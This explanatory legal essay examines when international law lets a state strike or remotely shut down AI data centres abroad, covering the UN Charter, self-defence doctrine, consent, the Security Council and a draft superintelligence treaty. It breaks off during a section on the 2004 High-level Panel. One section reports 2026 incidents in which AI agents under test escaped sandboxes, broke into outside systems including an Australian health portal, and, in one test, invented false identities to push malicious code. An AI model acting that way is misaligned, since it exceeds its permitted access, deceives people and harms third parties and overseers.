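# International law on striking or shutting down AI infrastructure abroad in an emergency

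## The rules on force and three test cases

International law restricts what a state may do when it believes that artificial intelligence (AI) systems in another country threaten it. These systems run in data centres, which are large buildings of networked computers, usually owned by private companies. If a government wanted to stop such a system quickly and could not get the local authorities to do it, it would have to hack into the computers remotely or destroy them. In this section, the acting state is the one that considers or takes such action, and the host state is the one where the AI systems or their data centre are located.

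No treaty specifically covers this situation, and the general rules support at least four positions. A state could wait until an attack has begun or the United Nations Security Council has given permission. It could use force once an attack is imminent. It could claim a right to act even earlier, arguing that waiting might mean catastrophe. Or it could leave self-defence aside and shut the systems down under rules that excuse the breach of lesser duties. Lawyers on all sides start from the same few provisions, which states wrote in 1945 with armies in mind.

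### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars every member from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban concerns states' international relations, so it does not govern what a government does to a data centre at home or what one company does to another. It binds states both by treaty and by custom, which is law formed by what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's main court, confirmed the customary rule in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the contra rebels. It also quoted the view of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that the ban is a conspicuous example of *jus cogens*, the small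 class of rules that states cannot set aside by agreement.

The Charter allows two exceptions. One is authorisation by the Security Council. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41. That article's examples include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which is wide enough to cover cutting a data centre off from the internet. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, Article 42 lets it take action by air, sea or land forces. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

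The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of a state to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its measures to the Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers dispute whether "occurs" permits action against an attack that has not yet begun. The Court expressed no view on that in 1986, because neither party relied on an imminent attack.

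### Force that falls short of an armed attack

Article 2(4) bans the use of *force*, while Article 51 allows a forcible reply to an *armed attack*. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court held that only the "most grave forms" of force amount to an armed attack. Less grave forms are still unlawful, but they do not justify self-defence.

The Court needed the distinction because the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. Its main complaint was that Nicaragua was helping to arm the rebels in El Salvador. The judges accepted that a state can commit an armed attack without using its own army, for instance by sending armed bands over a border. Such an operation qualifies if its "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. The Court rejected the American defence, holding that supplying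 rebels with weapons or logistical support did not meet this test, though it could still be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention.

A state can therefore suffer illegal force and have no right to respond with force. It may protest, take the matter to the Council, or apply pressure short of force. The Court cited a 1970 General Assembly declaration under which states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". The judgment does not specify how many deaths or how much damage would make an incident an armed attack. This vagueness is more of a problem for computer intrusions than for border skirmishes, because most people can tell a patrol from an invasion, while an intrusion may have no visible effect for weeks and then do serious damage within a minute.

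### The grounds a state can invoke

Public argument mostly concerns self-defence and Security Council authorisation, but a state has other legal grounds. Several appear in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary international law.

| Ground | What triggers it | Does it permit force? |
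|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host state's valid agreement to the action | Yes, within the limits the host sets |
| Retorsion | No trigger needed: the act is unfriendly but breaks no legal duty, such as expelling diplomats | No |
| Countermeasure | An earlier breach of international law by the state at which the measure is aimed | No |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, with no other way to avert it | Generally no; some lawyers would make room for minor force |
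| Self-defence | An armed attack; whether an imminent one suffices is disputed | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
| Council authorisation | A Council finding under Article 39 and a decision to act | Yes, if the decision provides for it |

Consent is the simplest of these, and a state with the host's consent would hardly need the others. Retorsion needs no legal justification, but it does not extend to interfering with a computer abroad. The choice between a countermeasure and a plea of necessity matters more for AI than in most disputes. A countermeasure must respond to a wrong, so the acting state has to show that the host state broke one of its own duties. A plea of necessity requires no wrongdoing, so it could in principle cover action against a machine that a company can no longer stop, even if neither the company nor the host state is at fault. The plea is weak where force is involved,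 because the articles do not let a state plead necessity for breaching a *jus cogens* rule, and the ban on force is the standard example of one.

### Three cases and two means

A legal ground that looks strong for one kind of AI emergency can be useless for another, so the arguments are easier to assess using three hypothetical cases.

In Case 1, an AI system running on commercial servers in the host state is attacking the acting state's power grid, and the host state cannot stop it within hours. The harm is clear, and there is very little time to act. But it is uncertain whether an attack by software counts as an armed attack, and who is responsible for it when the servers belong to a business that rents them to anyone.

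In Case 2, an AI system abroad has escaped its developer's control and nobody can readily stop it, but unlike in Case 1, it has hurt no one so far. The acting state's experts think it is dangerous, and the host state disagrees. Because the dispute is over a forecast, a state that intervened would be using its own reading of the evidence to override the host's authority on the host's territory.

Case 3 concerns a rival government's own project, which observers expect to reach superintelligence within months. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Unlike in Case 1, it is clear who is responsible for the project, but nothing has malfunctioned and the rival has committed no hostile act. The acting state fears the capability and what the rival might do with it.

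In each case the acting state can either shut the system down remotely or strike the data centre with a missile. In a remote shutdown, the state's operators enter the host's computers over the network and stop the system without physical damage. A missile strike is a use of force on any reading of the Charter, and it may kill people working in the building. The law on remote shutdowns is much less settled. States disagree about whether an operation that only stops computers from working can be a use of force, and even if it is not, it may violate the host's sovereignty. On the same facts, the acting state might therefore have a respectable legal case for the shutdown but none for the missile strike.

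### AI agents that entered other people's systems in 2026

Until recently the first two cases would have seemed hypothetical, but parts of them made the news in a series of incidents in 2026. All the incidents involved AI agents, which are language models that a developer gives a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, so that they can act as well as produce text.

The best-known incident began in early July, when OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was one piece of third-party software. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the working servers of Hugging Face, a New York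 company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. On 16 July Hugging Face published a notice attributing the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" (Hendrix, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, 2026). OpenAI identified the agents as its own only some days later.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations after a configuration error left test environments connected to the internet. Two of the three had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other trouble, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. The article also describes tests by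 the British government's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In one of the worst, an agent invented false identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

A smaller incident is the most relevant to international law. In June an OpenAI agent, working on an internal research task about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) said it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Thinkable Review's opinion piece *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* mentioned some doubt about whether the agent had hacked anything or merely read published information. OpenAI's notice to the Australian authorities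 removes most of that doubt. The company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model then read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November show that officials and the public learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to the Australians on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, using an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. It attributed the delay between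 discovering the incident and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

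Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the episode unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce and opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence and cyber security agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The taskforce's job included considering whether anyone had committed a crime. On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory security standards, with penalties for companies that fail to report incidents rapidly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from its own agencies, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. Albanese described the direct implications of the breach as "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A parliamentary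 committee later added 46 recommendations, including a licensing scheme for large data centres. None of these changes the law by itself, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

The debate in the United States was also about liability. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports law professors' views on whether OpenAI could face a prosecution or a negligence claim. Most thought a civil case was more likely. Hugging Face's head said his company would not sue for now. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so the intrusion gave no foreign government an obvious complaint under Article 2(4).

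No government is known to have treated any of these incidents as an armed attack. This is an inference from how governments behaved up to early December 2026, not from a published legal opinion. Australia responded to an intrusion into its own systems with investigators and draft legislation. The Nicaragua test leads to the same conclusion, because an agent that reads file names and leaves a test file behind falls far short of the scale and effects the Court had in mind. As far as anyone knows, no state had sent the agent either. Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, noted in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody had suggested that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion.

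The incidents were also less serious than the test cases in other ways. The Medicare agent crossed a border and entered a government's computers, as the system in Case 1 does, but it damaged nothing. The Hugging Face agents got out of their test environment, much like the system in Case 2, but they never copied themselves elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers throughout. A system that had moved itself to servers its developer did not control would be much harder to switch off. Alpert observed that Australia had weeks to work out where the intrusion came from and what it meant, whereas leaders in a more acute crisis might have minutes.

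## Waiting for an attack or for permission

The most restrictive position allows a state to use force abroad only if an armed attack has begun or someone entitled to permit the action has permitted it. Of the three test cases, only Case 1 involves an attack under way, so in Cases 2 and 3 the acting state would need permission from the host state or the Security Council, or under a treaty that the host state has joined.

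### The case for reading Article 51 narrowly

Supporters of this position read the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 literally, so an attack expected next month does not qualify. The French text, which has equal authority, is if anything stricter, because it refers to a member that *is* the object of armed aggression. The drafters also mentioned threats explicitly in other articles. Article 2(4) bans the threat of force as well as its use, and Article 39 lets the Security Council respond to a threat to the peace, but Article 51 mentions only an armed attack. Supporters conclude that the Council is responsible for dealing with threats and that a state acting alone must wait for an attack.

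This division suits the Charter's purpose. The preamble commits members to ensuring that armed force "shall not be used, save in the common interest", and a government that bombs a foreign data centre because of its own analysts' forecast has decided alone what the common interest is. Just Security's *The United Nations Charter at 75* sets out the standard view that the ban on force has no unwritten exceptions. On that view, anyone who claims a right to strike first has to find it in Article 51. The novelty of AI doesn't change this, because the International Court of Justice has held that the ban applies whatever the weapon, as a separate Just Security article points out.

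The drafting history mostly supports the restrictive view. The great powers' first draft of the Charter, from 1944, had no self-defence clause because they thought the right too obvious to need one. Latin American governments had recently agreed to treat an attack on one American state as an attack on all, and they feared that a veto in the Council would stop them from acting on that agreement. An American proposal resolved the problem, according to *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51*. An early version, in American delegation minutes published by the State Department, let a state defend itself if the Council "fails to prevent aggression", but the final text requires an armed attack. The drafters foresaw that the Council could be paralysed, which governments often cite when they want to act early, and their remedy was self-defence against an armed attack.

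At another meeting that month, an American official asked whether the United States could attack a hostile fleet that had set out but not yet struck. Harold Stassen, a delegate, replied that it could not, though it could send its own fleet to wait. The exchange has limited legal weight because it reflects one delegation's private understanding of a treaty that fifty states signed.

Many governments have defended the narrow reading since. In December 2004 a UN reform panel endorsed force against imminent attacks. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of well over 100 mostly developing countries, responded in 2005 that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. China took the same position that year and added that the Security Council should judge whether an urgent threat exists. China's view matters more than most here because it could easily be the host state or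 the acting state in an AI emergency. In its 2005 ruling on Uganda's military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect perceived security interests outside the article's strict limits. As in the Nicaragua case, however, the Court left open whether a state may use force against an imminent attack.

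The statements are not conclusive either. A bloc's declaration is a compromise between its members, and some of the states with the most capable armed forces, including the United States and Britain, claim a right to act before an attack lands. At a London conference in October 2026, lawyers debated whether the ban on force is changing fundamentally or is in another period of dispute, and discussed the risk of stretching self-defence to cover perceived future threats (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *London Conference On International Law 2026*, 2026). More than 100 experts based in the United States had already signed a letter about the American and Israeli attack on Iran that February. Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) called the attack a clear violation of the Charter. A lawyer could agree without holding the restrictive view, because most broader theories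 of self-defence also require an imminent attack.

The best practical argument for waiting is that forecasts can be wrong. An armed attack leaves evidence that other states can check, whereas in Case 2 the two governments' experts disagree about what a system might do. If the acting state's experts are wrong, it will have killed people in the host state for nothing and perhaps started a war. However, a sufficiently capable AI system might leave nobody able to respond after its first attack. Defenders of the restrictive view can reply that states should therefore go to the Council early, but that helps only if the Council acts.

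### Attacks that have been launched but have not landed

Few people think a state must wait for a missile already flying towards its capital to explode before it responds. In *War, Aggression and Self-Defence* (1988), Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, rejected anticipatory self-defence but accepted what he called interceptive self-defence, in which a state responds to an attack that the other side has irrevocably launched. In his view, such an attack has legally begun even if it has not yet caused damage. In his best-known example, he argued that if the American navy had sunk the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, it would have been intercepting an attack rather than anticipating one.

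Stassen's answer about the fleet contradicts Dinstein's theory, so the theory is a concession and not simply a restatement of what the drafters intended. It also covers more than it first appears to. Dinstein thought that Israel's opening strike in the 1967 war qualified because its neighbours appeared to have committed themselves to attacking, which is much harder to verify than the course of a fleet. Still, his theory concerns what the attacker has already done, while the *Caroline* formula, the nineteenth-century test of imminence, concerns how urgently the defender must act.

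It is difficult to say when software has been "launched" in this sense. Suppose a state hides malicious code in another's power grid and leaves it dormant. That state can still remove the code, so it has prepared an attack but not launched one. If the code has a timer and nobody can reach it any more, the case for interception is much stronger. If the code waits for a command, the launch may come a fraction of a second before the damage, which leaves no government time to decide anything.

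AI agents complicate this further because they choose their own steps. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026, an outside observer could hardly have said that an attack on Hugging Face was under way, and OpenAI could still have switched them off. A developer could not switch off a system that had copied itself onto servers around the world, so that copying looks like the irrevocable step Dinstein had in mind. But his test requires both that the course of events be irreversible and that it be an armed attack. The escaped system in Case 2 meets only the first requirement. Case 3 meets neither, because the rival government can stop its project whenever it likes.

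In Case 1, interceptive self-defence would help slightly. If the AI system had sent destructive commands to part of the grid and was working through the rest, the acting state would not have to wait for every substation to fail. But this would be harder to prove than the movement of a fleet, which a navy can photograph. The clearest evidence of what an AI system is about to do is usually in logs on the host state's computers, and the acting state might be able to read them only by breaking in.

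### Consent from the host state

If the host state agrees to the operation, nobody needs to settle when an attack begins. The agreement must come from someone who can speak for the state, such as the head of government, the foreign minister or an official with delegated authority. The company that owns the data centre cannot waive the state's rights, though it can make the operation unnecessary by switching off the machines itself. Consent must also be freely given. Telling the host state that the building will be bombed unless it agrees within the hour is a threat of force, and an agreement obtained that way would have no legal effect.

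The 2005 judgment on Uganda shows that consent covers only what the host state agreed to. The Congolese government had allowed Ugandan troops into the east of the country to deal with rebels near the border. The Court held that this did not cover operations deep inside the country, and that the Congo could withdraw its consent without any particular formality. By the same logic, permission to shut down one AI system remotely would not let the acting state copy the model, stay in the network to gather intelligence, or fire a missile if the shutdown failed. The host would also remain answerable for the lives of people in the building, so a government seems much more likely to accept foreign operators than a foreign air strike.

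Whether consent could come quickly enough depends on whom the acting state can reach. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI's warning sat unopened for almost 36 hours. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, welcomed it as a possible minimum on which rival states could agree. A hotline shortens only the time it takes to make contact. Whoever answers still has to find someone with authority to decide, and that person has to believe the caller and accept that the host state's own engineers cannot do the job.

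In Case 1, a friendly host might agree within hours, especially if it had arranged the procedure beforehand. In Case 2, the host has looked at the same facts and thinks the system is safe, so it would probably refuse. In Case 3, the host government is running the project, so asking it for permission to destroy the project amounts to asking it to stop.

### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council could legally deal with all three cases, because it needs only to find a threat to the peace, a phrase it has interpreted broadly. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, although it involved no attack. Ten years earlier it had ordered every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A dangerous AI system would fit within that practice. The Council could start by ordering the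 host state to cut off the data centre's power or network connection, and authorise other states to use force only if the host refused.

The main obstacle to Council authorisation is political. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) traces how states argued over whether there should be a veto, what it should cover and who should have it. The outcome lets the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, block any authorisation against themselves. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes, but not in votes on enforcement measures. Authorisation is therefore realistic against a host state that has no veto and no close ally with one. It is not realistic in Case 3 if the rival is a permanent member.

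Governments also disagree about which AI risks they should fear. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, described sharply different perceptions of AI risk in developed and developing countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN on 23 September 2026 that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). But a company's general warning doesn't mean that nine Security Council members would vote for action against a particular building.

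Even a united Council may be slow to authorise force. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion the same day, but it did not authorise military action until 29 November. The Council could act faster in an AI emergency if members had agreed beforehand on who would examine the evidence. If a veto blocks it, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend measures. But its recommendations are not binding, and on the restrictive view they cannot make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

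### Article XII of a draft superintelligence treaty

States could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance to let one another intervene. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. Its plan would cap the computing used to train AI, monitor large clusters of AI chips, and create a coalition led by the United States and China. The enforcement clause first appeared in September 2025 as *Article XII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. A revised text followed in November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

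The clause lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. The target need not have joined the treaty. Evidence that someone "imminently intends" to begin is enough, so the imminent event is the development work, not an attack. The September draft, from *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the trigger easier to meet because its Article II presumes that unauthorised development exceeding the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. In the November draft, the upper limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. If the presumption applied at that limit, repeating an ordinary commercial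 training run could expose a company's data centre to attack.

The treaty's Executive Council may recommend Protective Actions after it finds a violation, but a party can act before the Council or any other international body confirms the evidence. A separate dispute procedure gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The drafters hope this is fast enough that others will wait, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

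The permitted actions include sabotage by cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or facilities, so the clause covers both means in the test cases. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, which implies that the parties may not use a missile if a remote shutdown would work. The parties must also minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a loose standard for an attack on a building where people work.

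Force is meant to be a last resort, after sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. This order does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Almost any government that wanted to bomb a data centre would say that time was short, so skipping the earlier steps could easily become normal practice.

The acting party must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and commit to stopping once they are met. It may delay this for security reasons. The clause does not require it to publish its evidence, which other governments would most want to see. The statement also does not replace the immediate report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires of a state acting in self-defence.

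The action must end once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, once the target's chips or other relevant equipment have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or once the acting party concludes that the threat is over. The clause also bans occupation and regime change. These limits are sensible, but they set no deadline, and a target that still has its equipment depends on the coalition or its attacker to declare it safe.

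In return, the parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, an act of aggression or a justification for force, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. A government whose data centre had just been hit by another party would have to accept the strike as something it had agreed to allow. If it thought the strike went too far, it could argue that the action was not "measured" and that the promise therefore did not apply.

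The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. This is where the two drafts differ most:

| Point | September 2025 web text | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of an action | The Executive Council reviews it and reports to the Conference of the Parties | The Executive Council reviews it, with no report to a conference |
| Who certifies that the threat is over | The International Superintelligence Agency in one place, an undefined "AIAI" in another | The coalition |
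| Wording of duties | Usually "shall" | Usually the plain present, such as "Parties minimize collateral harm" |
| What necessity refers to | Preventing "activities" | Preventing "such activities", meaning the prohibited ones |

The new wording on necessity is an improvement. The plain present tense makes the duties sound less binding, although courts would look at the whole text before concluding that they were optional. The change in how strikes are reviewed matters more. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, the conference includes all parties and elects the Executive Council, so every member would hear about a contested strike. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Executive Council in the November plan initially consists of the United States and China and acts by unanimous consensus. The summary mentions no exception for a member whose own strike is under review. Without one,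 either country could block a finding against itself, much as it can in the Security Council.

### The appeal to Article 51

Article XII opens by claiming that states already have a right to self-defence under Article 51 and longstanding precedent, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. On the restrictive reading, this argument fails because training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model would be extremely dangerous once it existed. Dinstein's concession does not change this, because building a weapon comes much earlier than launching one.

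A treaty among the United States, China and their partners could not solve this problem by reinterpreting Article 51 of the UN Charter. An agreement among all of a treaty's parties does count in interpreting that treaty, but the Charter's parties are the UN's 193 members, and a coalition could not agree on behalf of the rest.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not show that a state may act alone. Chapter VII of the Charter and the sanctions on Iran concern what the Security Council may do. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was reportedly American and Israeli work, but neither government offered a legal justification that other states could accept or reject. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, they relied on earlier Council resolutions, not self-defence. The list also includes the June 2025 strikes on Iran, but citing them does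 not show that other states accepted them. It omits Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the Council condemned.

### Consent by treaty and its limits

The consent of the states that join is a better foundation for the clause. A party that accepts Article XII has agreed that others may act on its territory under certain conditions. If that consent is valid, an action within its terms does not breach Article 2(4), whatever Article 51 means.

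The African Union already has a provision of this kind in Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, which African states adopted in 2000. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. This right is much narrower than the one in MIRI's Article XII. Only the Union can act, only after a decision by its Assembly of heads of state and government, and only in response to atrocities defined in international law. MIRI's clause would let a single government act on its own assessment of a future danger, against members and non-members alike.

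The African Union's experience also suggests that consent given in advance by treaty is hard to use. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused it. Burundi refused, and the following month the Assembly declined to send troops without Burundi's agreement. There is also a dispute about whether the Union needs the UN Security Council's approval. In 2005 African governments accepted that it did, but suggested that approval could come after the intervention in urgent situations.

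Lawyers disagree about whether a government can withdraw, at the last moment, consent it gave in advance by treaty. Some argue that a state that has joined a treaty remains bound until it leaves by the agreed procedure. Others argue that force on a state's territory requires its consent at the time, so a government that objects while the aircraft are approaching may be breaking the treaty but has not consented to an attack. The second view seems safer for missile strikes, where a mistake is irreversible. Advance consent is easier to defend for a remote shutdown, where less is at stake.

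The clause has no legal effect against a state that never joined. Under a rule recorded in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its agreement. The draft treaty can deny non-parties access to chips, as If Anyone Builds It's *Article I* envisages, because its members control their own exports, but they cannot give themselves a legal right to bomb an outsider's data centre. The drafters also want states that withdraw to remain liable to Protective Actions, and they cite the sanctions that followed North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions are a poor precedent for a coalition acting without the Security Council, because the Council imposed them and can bind every UN member. The legal case is slightly stronger against a state that withdraws than against one that never joined, since it did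 once accept the clause, but it could still argue that its consent to force ended when it left.

Article 103 of the Charter is a further barrier, because it makes a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other treaty. A party to the MIRI agreement would therefore still have a duty not to use force against non-parties. Its promise not to treat a coalition strike as aggression would not bind the Security Council, which decides for itself whether an act is aggression.

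The most serious risk for the drafters is that the clause could void the whole agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is entirely void if it conflicts with a peremptory rule when states conclude it, so the other articles could not be saved by removing the offending one. The ban on aggression is such a rule. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory, and rules out any political, economic or military justification. A court would try to avoid voiding the treaty by reading Article XII as permitting only what the Charter already allows. The clause would then survive but give the coalition no additional right to strike a non-party.

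A narrower clause would avoid most of these objections. It could apply only to members and permit only remote shutdowns, after a technical body had confirmed the danger. Scher and colleagues mention a more radical option, in which the United States and China install kill switches in monitored chip clusters so that either country can permanently disable the other's. The host would have consented to the method of shutdown as well as the principle, and the acting state would not need to break in. But the switches would not cover hidden clusters or countries outside the treaty.

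None of this is likely soon. The MIRI team accepts that the political will for its agreement does not exist, and Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, sees no prospect of an arms-control-style deal because China would regard it as containment. MIRI proposes starting with smaller steps, including secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials. The planned hotline would be one such channel.

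Lawyers can work on the existing rules without waiting for a treaty. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to the technology companies' warnings. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group that has published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 experts. The group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. A similar statement on AI could help governments agree on what counts as an attack or who may consent to a shutdown, but it could not give that consent for them.

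## Force against an imminent attack

A government that has neither the host state's consent nor a Security Council resolution may still claim a right to strike first when an armed attack is imminent. This claim, called anticipatory self-defence, goes further than Dinstein's theory because the attacker need not have launched anything yet. It depends on what "imminent" means, and lawyers usually begin with the nineteenth-century dispute over the steamboat Caroline.

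### The Caroline affair, 1837 to 1842

In 1837 rebels in Upper Canada, now Ontario, rose against British rule. Some held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and American sympathisers supplied them using a steamboat called the *Caroline*. On 29 December militia under Royal Navy command crossed into the United States, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Jeremy Wright, then the British government's chief legal adviser, described the British reasoning in January 2017 in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*. The *Caroline* was not attacking anyone then, but the commander believed it had carried weapons to the rebels and that destroying it would stop further supplies. Wright put the number of dead at two, while the University of Alabama Press mentions one American.

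The American minister in London demanded redress in May 1838, calling the raid a breach of American sovereignty, according to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*. In 1840 New York arrested McLeod, a Canadian, and charged him with murder over the raid. Britain replied that he was not personally answerable because the raid was an official act. In a letter of 24 April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, accepted that principle but asked Britain to justify the raid. Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

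Webster wrote that Britain therefore had to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough. Much the same questions arise over a data centre, including whether the acting state could have warned the operator, waited until the building was empty, or shut the system down remotely.

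Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to Washington to settle several disputes, accepted Webster's principle in 1842 but insisted that the raid satisfied it. He also regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time. Webster repeated the formula on 6 August and let the matter drop, although the two governments had not agreed on whether the raid met it. In September, The Spectator reported that their letters had brought the question to a compromise.

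The *Caroline* affair is also a doubtful example of anticipatory self-defence. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, suggests that the raid may have been a response to an attack already in progress. If so, Webster's words, now the standard test for anticipatory self-defence, were written about an attack that had already begun.

### How the right is said to have survived the Charter

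Webster wrote when international law still allowed states to go to war, so supporters of anticipatory self-defence have to explain why his formula still matters under the UN Charter. They point to Article 51, which provides that nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent right" of self-defence, and they take "inherent" to mean that states already had this right under customary law. On that reading, the article's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" describes the most obvious case for self-defence without excluding others. Wright presented this as Britain's long-standing view.

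The International Court of Justice agreed in its Nicaragua judgment that "inherent" refers to a customary right, without deciding how far that right extends. Opponents reply that if the older custom survived in full, the drafters' condition about an armed attack has no effect. They can also question whether the rule in one exchange of letters had become a general custom by 1945. There is some evidence that it had, since the Nuremberg and Tokyo war crimes tribunals implicitly accepted Webster's formula, as O'Meara notes. But the tribunals were applying pre-Charter law to individual defendants.

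A supporter could instead argue that states have created or revived the right through their conduct since 1945. O'Meara finds credible arguments on both sides. Most scholars now accept some right to act against an imminent attack, but a 2010 study by Tom Ruys, a Belgian international lawyer, found that a large group of states consistently opposed it. A state that acted on this basis would therefore have a respectable legal argument, but many governments would reject it.

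### The standards published since 2004

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 made it an urgent question at the United Nations when a state may use force before it is attacked. In his *Note by the Secretary-General* (2004), Kofi Annan recalled warning the General Assembly of deep divisions over when force was appropriate. He had appointed a 16-member High-level Panel to propose answers. In paragraph 188 of its report, the Panel accepted that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. In paragraphs 189 to 192, it refused to extend this to threats that are not imminent and opposed rewriting Article 51.

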